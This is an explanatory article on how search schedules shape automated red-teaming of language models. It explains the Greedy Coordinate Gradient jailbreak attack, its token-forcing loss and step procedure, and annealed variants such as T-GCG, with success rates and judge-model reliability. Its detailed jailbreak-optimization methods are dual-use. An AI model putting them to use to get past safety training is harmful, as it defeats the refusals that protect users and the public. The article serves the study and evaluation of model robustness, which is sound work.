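# How annealing and continuation schedules shape what red-team optimizers can find

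## What a red-team optimizer searches for, and what its schedule controls

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Attacks on language models are usually text. A tester repeatedly rewords a forbidden request, looking for a version that gets past the model's training to refuse. Automated red-teaming leaves this trial and error to a program. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of more than 120 papers, treats such programs as search algorithms, each with a space of possible inputs, a goal, and an operation that turns one input into the next.

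Many of these programs follow a schedule, a rule for changing the search's settings as it runs. A search may become more selective over time, or start with an easy version of the task and move on to the real one.

### From text to a search problem

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The Llama-2 models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the most common set-up, the tester leaves the request unchanged and the program chooses the tokens that follow it, called the suffix. A suffix of 20 tokens has 32,000²⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁹⁰, and a typical run examines about a quarter of a million of them. Gradient descent, the standard tool of machine learning, lowers a number through many tiny adjustments, so it can't be applied directly to tokens, which have no intermediate values.

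The program also needs a number to lower. Whether the model does what the test forbids is a yes-or-no matter, and for nearly every suffix the answer is no, which gives no hint of where to look next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used a substitute that many later attacks share: the probability that the model opens its answer with a few words of agreement. Their reasoning was that a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. Write x for the request plus the suffix, and t₁ to tₘ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss, the number that the search minimizes, is then

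L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

The token-forcing loss is the negative log-probability of the whole target opening. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole opening has a probability of 0.35 and the loss is 1.05. The loss is zero when the model gives every target token a probability of 1.

Zou and colleagues chose a target opening that repeats the request in an affirmative form. A complete forbidden answer would be too narrow a target, since a model could comply in many different wordings. They also needed more than a single agreeable word, which a suffix could produce merely by changing the subject.

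### One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The search method in the same paper, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is the field's historical baseline. It needs access to the model's internals. Each step in the 2023 experiments went as follows:

1. Write the token at each of the 20 positions as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a one at the current token and zeros everywhere else. The loss is a smooth function of these numbers, so one backward pass through the model gives its derivative for every token at every position, including the tokens that are not there. Each derivative is a rough forecast of how the loss would change if that token came in.
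2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising forecasts. That leaves 5,120 single-token swaps out of about 640,000.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random: pick a position, then pick a token from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates, compute the true loss of each, and make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

The exact check in the last step is necessary because the forecasts are accurate only for small changes, and a token swap is a large change. After 500 steps, the program has tested 256,000 candidates.

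GCG samples token swaps at random, but its selection is greedy: it always picks the tested candidate with the lowest loss. It does not compare that candidate with the suffix it replaces, so the loss rises when all 512 candidates are worse.

GCG produced the exact target string in 88% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two open models of the time. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms of this type, counts more than 30 later methods based on GCG. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on 80% of held-out requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for safety, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

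### Low loss is not yet a failure

A GCG run ends with a low-loss suffix, but the model may still not do anything forbidden. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 GCG attacks on four models by hand. As the loss fell, the models refused outright less often but gave more incomplete and off-topic answers, and more than 80% of the attacks still failed. Even when the researchers wrote the target opening into the model's answer themselves, which amounts to a loss of zero, the success rate did not rise much.

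Suffixes with higher losses can also succeed. *AmpleGCG* (2024) tracked the candidates in a GCG run on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found many that worked despite having higher losses than the one GCG would pick. Low-loss suffixes that failed tended to have a high loss on the first target token. For example, suppose one suffix gives the first target token a probability of 0.05 and the other nine 0.99 each, for a total loss of about 3.1. Another gives all ten tokens 0.7, for a loss of about 3.6. GCG would pick the first suffix, even though the model will almost never start with the target opening and may refuse instead.

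A search can therefore find a prompt that makes the model fail and then discard it. For the most effective attack variant in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), the share of runs that found a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that returned one at the end. A tester who scores only the last suffix of each run will miss such cases.

### Who decides that an attack worked

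A search is usually summarized by its attack success rate, which is the number of test requests for which it found a failure divided by the number of requests tried. The name is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals reached, though a search may make hundreds of attempts at each goal.

Prefix matching is the test of an attack's success that takes the least compute. It searches the response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none, even if the response is gibberish. Alternatively, a second AI model, called a judge model, can read the response and rate whether it is harmful. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored GCG both ways in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B,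 the success rate was 93.3% by prefix matching and 62.6% by the judge. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%.

Judge models make mistakes. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked several against human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of its alarms was false. Three general chat models used as judges raised few false alarms but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. A search that relied on the weakest of them could report only about six of every hundred real failures it produced.

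*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, with judge models doing only slightly better than chance on average when compared with 6,642 human labels. But the labellers saw only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample leans towards hard cases and shows little about failures which that judge missed.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate is on average

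(share of real failures caught) × α + (share of harmless responses flagged) × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems both fail on half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed failures on the second.

### Five choices in every search

Any search of this kind fixes five things, and the success rate depends on all of them.

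| Choice | What it settles | GCG in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | the number to minimize | token-forcing loss on an agreeable opening |
| Allowed moves | which inputs one step can reach | one token swap anywhere in a 20-token suffix |
| Starting point | the input before the first step | a row of exclamation marks |
| Schedule | how the settings change during the run | none for a single request |
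| Budget | how much computation the search may use | 500 steps of 512 candidates |

Changing the objective alone can make a large difference. When Zhu and colleagues gave GCG a target opening closer to the way Llama-3 naturally starts its answers, the success rate on that model rose from 16% to 70%. Changing the allowed moves as well, so that the optimizer could write the whole prompt instead of only a suffix, raised it to 80%.

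The difference between GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt is smaller. AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tests token swaps only there, whereas GCG tests swaps across the whole suffix. With the same suffix length, batch size and number of steps, GCG elicited the exact target string in 88% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Where the tokens are placed also matters. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) adapted GCG to place them before the request, and in the diffusion-model experiments that placement worked substantially better than a suffix.

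*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studies defences in a toy setting where the only forbidden output is the word "purple". Against some of the models, GCG needed a longer suffix, more steps and sometimes a hand-written suffix as its starting point before it found an attack easily.

The effect of a step budget depends partly on how it is divided among runs. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) split GCG's usual 500 steps into ten runs of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Part of the gain comes from the method's new rule for ranking suffixes, which gives extra weight to the hardest requests. When they used this rule only to pick which runs to continue, and picked the final suffix by plain average loss, the rate was 55.0%.

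Scoring can also conceal a difference in budget. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier comparison in which a rival method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The rival drew 392 responses per request and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while GCG had a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The gap between the two scores may therefore have little to do with the methods.

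A fair test of a schedule therefore has to keep the other four choices the same. Few published comparisons fix all four, although *Claudini* at least used the same amount of computation and the same suffix length for every method.

### Three kinds of schedule

The temperature of a search sets how readily it accepts a worse option. At zero it takes only the best, which is how GCG chooses among its 512 candidates. The search can then get stuck at a local minimum, a suffix that no single swap improves even though far better ones exist. Tan and colleagues let GCG sample its shortlist and its next suffix at random, weighted toward better candidates, so that it sometimes picks a slightly worse one and can escape the minimum. Annealing means lowering the temperature during the run, and a body of theory rooted in statistical physics covers how slowly it has to fall.

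Tokens are discrete, so relaxation replaces the token at each position with a weighted mixture, such as 60% of one token and 40% of another, whose weights gradient descent can adjust smoothly. Since a real prompt cannot contain mixtures, a schedule has to push each position towards a single token before the end, and the loss may jump as this happens. GBDA, an early relaxation method, produced no exact target strings on either model in the 2023 comparison.

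In an easy-to-hard schedule, or continuation, the search solves a simple problem and uses the solution as the starting point for a harder one. GCG already had such a schedule for universal suffixes, which have to work on many requests. It begins with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimizing for all the requests from the start.

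### Two open questions

If a schedule affects only how soon a search finds failures, a poor schedule wastes money, and a larger budget makes up for it. If it also affects which failures the search finds, two teams with the same budget but different schedules could report different weaknesses in the same model, and a developer who fixed everything both teams reported could still miss a whole group of failures.

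Runs of the same method can produce jailbreaks of very different strength. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes for the model Gemma2, each optimized on a single request. Most worked on more than 2% of the other requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The schedule was the same throughout, so a test of schedules has to separate their effect from ordinary variation between runs.

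The other question is what we can conclude about a model when a search finds no failure in it.

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests found no universal jailbreak for two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A universal jailbreak here means an attack that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. The paper adds that this result "does not guarantee security". The attack components allow more than 10⁸ combinations, of which FAR.AI ran a small sample, and the tests excluded every method that adapts to the model's responses or internals, including GCG. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the result as no universal jailbreak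 for less than an estimated $14,000.

Developers also publish results of this type. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two of its models, has separate sections on jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, and prompt injection, where hostile instructions reach the model inside material it processes. Newer models resist plain harmful requests better than older ones, but Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in a review of jailbreak research that this does not make them robust to deliberate attacks. They also found that when a model plans and uses tools, a harmless final answer can hide unsafe intermediate steps.

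A low or zero attack success rate may mean that the model is sound, that the search settled in the wrong region, or that the judge missed a real failure. People use this rate to decide whether to release, buy or regulate a model, but the rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Distinguishing these explanations with Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how often the search would have found a failure if one existed, and safety reports seldom include that estimate.

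## Choosing a cooling schedule for a discrete search

In the early 1980s, chip designers found that simulated annealing partly solved the problem of searches getting stuck in local minima. Its cooling schedule sets how quickly the temperature falls.

### The Metropolis rule

The method has two independent origins. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, used it to design computers at IBM. Černý (1985), in *Thermodynamical Approach to the Traveling Salesman Problem*, used it to look for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Both adapted a rule that Metropolis and colleagues had devised in 1953 to simulate atoms in a hot material. Applied to a prompt, it works like this:

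1. Make a small random change to the current input and compute ΔL, the change in loss.
2. If the loss falls or stays the same, accept the change.
3. If the loss rises, accept the change with probability exp(−ΔL/T), where T is the temperature. Otherwise keep the old input.
4. After a set number of steps, lower T.

A change that raises the loss by 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at temperature T = 1, a 0.7% chance at T = 0.1 and no chance at T = 0. The chance depends only on the ratio of the loss increase to T, so a temperature that suits one loss function may be far too hot or too cold for another. Annealed versions of GCG apply this acceptance rule to token swaps.

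Kirkpatrick and colleagues had to divide a processor of about 5,000 circuits between two chips with as few connecting pins as possible. They started at T = 10, where the search accepted nearly every change, and multiplied the temperature by 0.9 at each stage. A stage normally lasted 50,000 accepted changes, and the run stopped when three stages in a row fell short of that number. The two chips ended up with 353 and 321 pins. Runs at zero temperature, with the same moves and objective, ended with about 700 pins per chip. The budgets were not equal, however, because a zero-temperature run stops as soon as it gets stuck.

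Černý placed 100 points on a circle, where the shortest trip is obvious, and started from a random route 24 times as long. Each step reversed a stretch of the route, and after about 25,000 steps at falling temperatures, the search found the shortest trip. When Černý instead swapped two points and left the stretch between them unchanged, the search ended in a local minimum at similar temperatures. The route contained loops, and undoing a loop by swaps meant passing through many longer routes. The choice of moves determines which barriers a search has to cross, so a schedule that works with one set of moves may fail with another.

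### Wide basins and deep basins

If the temperature T stays constant for long enough, the search settles into the Boltzmann distribution, visiting each input x with probability proportional to exp(−L(x)/T). This holds if the search is as likely to propose a move from one input to another as it is to propose the reverse move.

A basin of n inputs that all have loss L therefore has a total weight of n × exp(−L/T). At a high temperature the exponential is close to 1 for every basin, so the number of inputs decides where the search spends its time. At a low temperature the exponential dominates and the search favours the lowest loss. A wide, shallow basin and a narrow, deep one have equal weight at

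T = (difference in loss) / ln(ratio of their sizes)

Above this temperature, the search spends more time in the wide basin. It also divides its time unequally between two basins of equal depth but different width, at any temperature.

Cooling starts the search hot, so that it crosses barriers easily, and ends it cold, so that it favors the deep basin. The search can get stuck in a shallower basin if it becomes too cold to cross barriers before it is cold enough to favor the deep one.

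### Hajek's theorem

Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, worked out exactly how slowly the temperature has to fall. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest rise in loss that a search must accept on its way to an input with a lower loss. Let d* be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not a global one. If the temperature at step k is

T_k = c / ln(k + 1)

then the probability that the search is at a global minimum tends to 1 exactly when c is at least d*. With a smaller c it does not. The theorem assumes that the moves can lead from any input to any other.

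Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the result through repeated attempts to escape. At temperature T, an attempt to leave a minimum of depth d* succeeds with a probability of about exp(−d*/T), which becomes (k + 1)^(−d*/c) under Hajek's schedule. If c is at least d*, the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, and the search always escapes eventually. If c is smaller, the sum is finite, and the search may stay in the wrong basin forever.

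The drawback is that the schedule is extremely slow. With c = 2, the temperature is 0.29 after a thousand steps, 0.145 after a million and 0.097 after a billion. Halving the temperature requires squaring the number of steps. The tester would also need to know d*, which depends on barriers that the search has not yet reached.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything useful about a run of ordinary length. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis call such long-run analyses "largely irrelevant" to practice, because the constants in the error bounds are often larger than the number of possible inputs. The bounds can't establish that annealing is better than checking every input in turn. For very long runs, a random walk that doesn't use the loss has a better guarantee of visiting a global minimum at some point.

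### Why practice cools faster

Most users follow Kirkpatrick and colleagues and cool geometrically, multiplying the temperature by a constant such as 0.9 at each stage. Strenski and Kirkpatrick (1991), in *Analysis of Finite Length Annealing Schedules*, concede that this form has "little theoretical basis", but report that it usually gives satisfactory results in chip design. They attribute this to many hard problems having small valleys inside large ones. Hajek's schedule is based on a single critical barrier, while a geometric schedule spreads its steps evenly over barriers of every size, with as many steps between T = 1 and T = 0.1 as between 0.1 and 0.01.

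Geometric cooling does not guarantee that the search will eventually leave the wrong basin. The probability of escape at each step shrinks so fast that the sum over all steps is finite, which leaves some chance that the search never escapes. Slower cooling reduces this chance, but extra steps after the search has frozen have almost no effect.

A short run may not benefit from a nonzero temperature. Strenski and Kirkpatrick studied a problem with only 70 possible solutions, so they could calculate the average result of any schedule exactly. They used an optimizer to choose the temperature at each step. For runs of up to 14 steps, the best schedule stayed at zero temperature throughout. For longer runs, the best schedules began with four steps at zero, jumped to a high temperature, cooled, and finished with eight to ten steps at zero. The 14-step threshold is specific to this small problem,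 but the result shows that the best schedule depends on the number of steps available. GCG's greedy selection is therefore not necessarily a mistake in a run of 500 steps.

Later work also did not single out one form of cooling. Cohn and Fielding (1999), in *Simulated annealing*, give examples in which a constant temperature or fast cooling is justified in both theory and practice. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than holding it at one good value, but they cite an experiment in which the choice among three cooling schedules changed solution quality by as much as 10%. A chip designer can accept a layout that is 10% worse, but a red-team attack either works or doesn't, so a gap of that size could cause a search to miss a model failure that a better schedule would have found.

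### Two basins and a barrier

Suppose a search space has two basins. Basin A contains 10,000 strings with loss 1, and basin B contains one string with loss 0. Every route between them passes through a string with loss 3. The tester is looking for a loss below 0.5, so only the string in B qualifies.

Basin A has a weight of 10,000 × exp(−1/T) and basin B a weight of 1. The weights are equal when T = 1/ln(10,000), or about 0.109. The search tends toward B only below this temperature.

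To leave A, the search has to climb from loss 1 to loss 3. At T = 0.109, a single attempt succeeds with probability exp(−2/0.109), or about one in 10⁸. A is the only local minimum that is not global, and its depth is 2, so the smallest c that Hajek's schedule permits is 2. With c = 2, the schedule reaches T = 0.109 when ln(k + 1) = 2 × ln(10,000), which is at step 10⁸, the same number as in the escape probability.

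| Temperature | B's share of the two basins' weight | Attempts per climb out of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 55 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 22,000 |
| 0.174 | 3% | 100,000 |
| 0.109 | 50% | 100 million |
| 0.08 | 96% | 72 billion |

With 10⁵ steps, the search is likely to climb out of A only while the temperature is above about 0.174. At that temperature B has 3% of the weight, so the run has at most about a 3% chance of ending in B. Geometric cooling does worse because it spends few steps near the useful temperature. With 50 stages of 2,000 steps each, starting at T = 10 and multiplying the temperature by 0.9 after each stage, the chance is below 1%. The run will almost always end in A, and a tester who looks at its final string will then report nothing below 0.5.

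Even these figures are optimistic if only a few routes cross the barrier, because most climbs out of A then lead straight back into it. Many separate routes would make escape easier. The example is also small enough that a search could find B by chance at high temperature and record it, or find it by checking all 10,001 strings. A tester can't count on either with 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

### Restarts and reheating

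The simplest remedy is to run the search again from another starting point. If one run has hit rate g, then R independent runs find the target at least once with probability

1 − (1 − g)^R

If one run in a hundred ends in B, 300 runs have a 95% chance of finding it. They take 3 × 10⁷ steps in total, less than a third of what Hajek's schedule needs merely to give the two basins equal weight.

Wang, Machta and Katzgraber (2014), in *Comparing Monte Carlo methods for finding ground states of Ising spin glasses*, measured the most efficient length for an annealing run. A spin glass is a model magnet in which each spin points up or down and the forces between neighbours conflict, so no arrangement satisfies them all and the landscape has many local minima. On one hard instance with 512 spins, the most efficient runs were about 5,000 sweeps long, where a sweep gives every spin one chance to flip.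 Beyond that length, several shorter runs worked better than one long run with the same total computation. The gain from splitting GCG's 500 steps among several runs fits this pattern.

Restarts rarely help when each run is very unlikely to succeed. If the success rate is one in a million, a thousand runs have a 0.1% chance of finding a good solution. Rates this low can easily occur when a good solution has many independent parts. A greedy search that gets each of 20 parts right half the time gets all of them right about once in a million runs. Annealing can repair one part while leaving the others mostly intact. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example by Hajek with N separate small problems, in which annealing at a well-chosen constant temperature finds the optimum in time polynomial in N, faster than repeated greedy descent from random starting points.

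Reheating raises the temperature of a search that has got stuck and then cools it again, so the search keeps part of what it has found. Černý suggested it as a way out of local minima. In *Optimization by thermal cycling*, Möbius, Neklioudov and colleagues (1997) developed it into a separate method that alternates bursts of heating with greedy descent. It was far more efficient than ordinary annealing on the travelling salesman problem, particularly when the program kept an archive of good routes to work on.

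Reheating helps when the current solution is nearly right and a moderate disturbance can fix it. It does little for the search stuck in basin A. At T = 0.2, a climb succeeds about once every 22,000 attempts, but A still has 98.5% of the weight.

### Cooling by feedback

An adaptive schedule sets the cooling rate from measurements taken during the run. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed tracking how steeply the average loss changes with temperature, which physicists call the specific heat. The search can estimate it by dividing the variance of the loss at a single temperature T by T². A peak in the specific heat means that the solution is reorganizing, so the search should cool slowly there.

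"Optimization by Simulated Annealing" describes arranging 98 chips on a module and finding two peaks in specific heat, the rate at which the average objective value changes with temperature. At the hotter peak, chips with related functions gathered into clusters. At the cooler one, the clusters stayed in place while local rearrangements shortened the wiring. A constant cooling rate would have spent many of its steps at temperatures where the average objective value changed little.

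Strenski and Kirkpatrick describe the most elaborate early version, which Lam and Delosme developed. It also adjusts move size so that the search accepts about 44% of moves. Nourani and Andresen (1998) discuss a related rule, constant thermodynamic speed, which keeps the search at a steady distance from the Boltzmann distribution as it cools.

These methods save a tester from guessing the schedule in advance, and they are useful when the important changes happen in a narrow range of temperatures. But they rely on the search being close to the Boltzmann distribution, so that its recent fluctuations represent the whole landscape. In the two-basin example, the loss stays almost constant at 1 while the search is trapped in A, so the measured specific heat is close to zero. The rule then speeds up the cooling, even though the search needs more time to escape A.

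### Several temperatures at once

Parallel tempering does not lower the temperature at all. It runs several copies of the search side by side, each at its own constant temperature, and from time to time proposes that two neighbours exchange their inputs. If the copies have temperatures T and T′ and losses L and L′, the exchange goes ahead with probability

min(1, exp[(1/T − 1/T′)(L − L′)])

Suppose the copy at T = 0.1 holds a string from A with loss 1, and the copy at T = 0.2 has found B with loss 0. The exponent is (10 − 5) × (1 − 0) = 5, which is positive, so the exchange always goes ahead and B moves to the colder copy. The reverse exchange would have a probability of exp(−5), or about 0.7%. Low-loss inputs therefore collect in the colder copies while the hotter ones keep exploring.

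In parallel tempering, an input stuck at a low temperature can move to a hotter copy, cross the barrier there and come back. Machta and Ellis (2011), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Rough Free Energy Landscapes*, explain that the crossing time then grows as a power of the barrier's height, whereas at a single temperature it usually grows exponentially. Parallel tempering is therefore useful when high barriers are the main obstacle and the budget allows a long run. It does not make B any less rare, since some copy still has to land on that one string. The temperatures also have to be close enough together for the copies to exchange inputs.

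Population annealing, which Machta (2010), in *Population Annealing with Weighted Averages*, credits to Hukushima and Iba, cools many copies together. Each time the temperature falls from T to T′, the program duplicates some copies and deletes others. The expected number of copies made from an input with loss L is

exp[−(1/T′ − 1/T) × L] / Q

where Q is the population's average of the numerator, which keeps the population about the same size. The copies then take some ordinary Metropolis steps at the new temperature. When T falls from 0.2 to 0.125, an input with loss 0 leaves about 20 times as many copies as one with loss 1.

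When 10,000 copies of the two-basin search have settled at T = 1, an average of 2.7 of them are in B, and the chance that at least one is there is 93%. As the temperature falls to 0.109, duplication alone raises B's share to about half of the population, so no copy has to cross the barrier at low temperature. This works because the population found B before the barrier became impassable. A population of 100 would probably have missed B, leaving no copies there to duplicate.

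Wang and colleagues compared the methods on about 5,000 spin glasses of each of four sizes. With 64 or 216 spins, population annealing and repeated simulated annealing did about equally well. With 512 or 1,000 spins, population annealing was far more likely to find the lowest-energy state. On the hard 512-spin instance, its chance of success was 10 to 100 times higher for the same amount of computation, over a realistic range of compute budgets. Choosing a better run length for simulated annealing only about doubled its efficiency, so in that case redistributing the copies helped much more than tuning the schedule. Parallel tempering performed almost identically to population annealing.

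Machta and Ellis compared population annealing with parallel tempering in a model with two wells. For large systems, population annealing gets close to the Boltzmann distribution sooner, but its remaining error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the computation. Parallel tempering eventually becomes more accurate because its error shrinks exponentially. Population annealing is the better choice when a tester needs a reasonably accurate answer soon and has many processors to share the work. A related technique, annealed importance sampling, uses weights similar to those in population annealing to estimate how common rare inputs are.

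Population annealing also provides a check on its own result. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the original copies had descendants at the end, giving more weight to larger families, and required an effective number of at least 100. If nearly the whole population descends from one or two early copies, the result depends heavily on chance. If the population follows the Boltzmann distribution and contains many copies of the best input found, a better input is unlikely to exist, because it should have left even more copies.

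Such a check takes a lot of compute for a language model, because calculating each loss requires a pass through the network. If the 256,000 evaluations of a standard GCG run were divided among a population of 10,000, each copy would get only about 25.

### What no schedule can promise

All these recommendations depend on the landscape. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible loss functions. The result holds for any performance measure based on the sampled losses, as long as both algorithms have tested the same number of different inputs. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest.

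Averaged over all possible loss functions, no rule for choosing the next input is better than any other, whatever its temperature. This average gives equal weight to every assignment of losses to inputs, so the losses seen so far contain no information about the next input's loss.

No cooling schedule can guarantee a low miss rate on every model. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalizing from an algorithm's results on a few sample problems. A red-team schedule that worked well on last year's models may do badly on a new one, particularly if the developer has trained the new model against the attacks the schedule tends to find.

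The usual reply is that real problems make up a tiny and highly structured part of that collection. In a typical member of it, changing one token would produce an unrelated loss, so GCG would be useless because it could not predict the effect of new tokens. Wolpert and Macready accept this point. In their account, an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it faces, and geometric cooling may suit chip design because chip layouts have valleys within valleys.

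A tester can tune a schedule on similar problems. *Learning Complexity of Simulated Annealing* proves that the number of sample problems needed to learn a nearly optimal schedule grows no faster than the square root of the schedule's length. A schedule four times as long would require at most about twice as many samples. But the proof assumes that the samples and the later problems come from the same class. A tester can't be sure that this assumption holds for a newly trained model until the search has found some of the model's failures.

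## Setting the temperature when tokens are swapped one at a time

GCG chooses which tokens to try, then which tested suffix to keep. Either choice can use a temperature, and T-GCG, by Tan and colleagues, uses one for each.

### Two places for a temperature

Instead of shortlisting the 256 most promising tokens at each position, T-GCG draws 256 at random and gives token j the probability

P(j) = exp(−g_j / T₁) / Σ_m exp(−g_m / T₁)

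where g_j is the derivative of the loss for that token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The program then builds a batch of suffixes from the shortlists, computes their true losses, and moves to suffix b with probability

P(b) = exp(−Δ_b / T₂) / Σ_m exp(−Δ_m / T₂)

where Δ_b is the loss of suffix b minus the lowest loss in the batch. As T₂ approaches zero, the lowest-loss suffix wins every time, as in plain GCG.

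The formula for T₂ looks like the Metropolis rule, but it compares the new suffixes only with one another. Like plain GCG, the search can't reject them all and keep the current suffix.

T₂ acts on true losses, whereas T₁ acts on forecasts, which are often wrong. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the forecasts rank 64 shortlisted tokens for a one-token suffix. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true losses and 0 means none, the forecasts scored 0.044. The score rose to 0.285 when the researchers penalized tokens whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model) were far from the current token's. The forecasts may still separate the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary, but setting T₁ low enough to favour a few shortlisted tokens helps little if the forecasts rank the shortlist almost at random.

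### How quickly T-GCG cools

Tan and colleagues lowered T₁ at every step, or epoch:

T₁ = 0.01 × 0.96^epoch

The temperature halves about every 17 steps and has fallen about 3,500-fold by step 200. This is geometric cooling with only one step at each temperature.

Suppose the derivatives of two tokens differ by 0.001. At the start, the better token is 1.1 times as likely to enter the shortlist on any one draw. This ratio rises to 2.2 at step 50 and about 375 at step 100, and by step 200 the worse token has practically no chance against the better one. If the derivatives differ by 0.1, the ratio is already 22,000 at the start, so the search is nearly greedy from the first step. A tester should therefore check the spread of the derivatives before choosing T₁.

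The effect of a very low T₁ also depends on whether the code lets the 256 draws repeat a token. If it doesn't, the shortlist becomes the same as GCG's. If it does, the shortlist shrinks towards a single token drawn 256 times, which leaves about one swap to try at each position.

The other temperature follows the loss:

T₂ = α × loss

where α is a constant. Suppose the current loss is 2 and the losses in the batch are 0.01 apart. With α = 0.005, T₂ is 0.01 and the search picks the best suffix 63% of the time. With α = 0.01, it does so 39% of the time.

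T₂ falls only when the loss falls, so a search that gets stuck at a high loss keeps its temperature. The specific-heat rule can instead cool a trapped search faster. But T₂ also doesn't rise when the search is stuck, so it may stay too low for the search to escape.

### T-GCG against plain GCG

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-1B with AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. They ran each attack with ten random seeds, for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step. That is 8% of the evaluations in a standard GCG run, and they relied on the temperature to compensate for the smaller number.

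| Search | Success by prefix matching | Success by judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GCG | 68.7% (5.1) | 39.9% (3.2) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.005 | 73.6% (4.8) | 37.8% (5.3) |
| T-GCG, α = 0.01 | 66.9% (3.6) | 31.8% (3.8) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations in percentage points. At α = 0.005, T-GCG gained 4.9 points when scored by prefix matching and lost 2.1 points when scored by the judge. Neither difference is much larger than one standard deviation.

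If the standard deviations describe the spread across seeds, each difference between ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2 points. The gain measured by prefix matching is slightly more than two standard errors, which is weak evidence when the table allows several comparisons. The loss measured by the judge is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The clearest result is that the hotter search did worse. At α = 0.01, the judge-scored rate was 8.1 points below plain GCG, or about five standard errors. Doubling α while keeping the T₁ schedule the same lowered the rate by 6.7 points by prefix matching and 6.0 points by judge scoring.

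Tan and colleagues did not report a run that used only one of the two temperatures, or one that held T₁ constant. A difference between T-GCG and GCG could therefore come from either temperature, and it would not show that annealing T₁ had any effect.

They also say that annealing diversifies the search, but they report no measure of diversity. They could have used their ten seeds to measure it, by counting the share of requests that at least one of the ten runs breaks. For example, two searches could have the same average success rate because each breaks 40 of 100 requests per run. Over ten runs, a search that breaks the same 40 every time would break 40 in total, while one that breaks a new random 40 each time would break about 99.

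For a single request, the natural measure is the share of positions at which two successful suffixes differ, compared with the share for plain GCG. Tan and colleagues had their judge rate the novelty of some responses, but that scale concerns the harmful content of the answer, and they applied it to plain GCG attacks on another model.

### Annealing with 500 steps

*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that gave annealing more steps. It ran GCG with and without simulated annealing for 500 steps on 100 AdvBench requests. With a separate suffix for each request, annealing changed the success rate from 69% to 68% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 99% to 98% on Vicuna-7B. With one suffix for many requests, annealing changed the success rate on new requests from 84% to 88% on Llama-2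 and from 98% to 94% on Vicuna. Annealing showed no consistent benefit in these scores, which all come from prefix matching.

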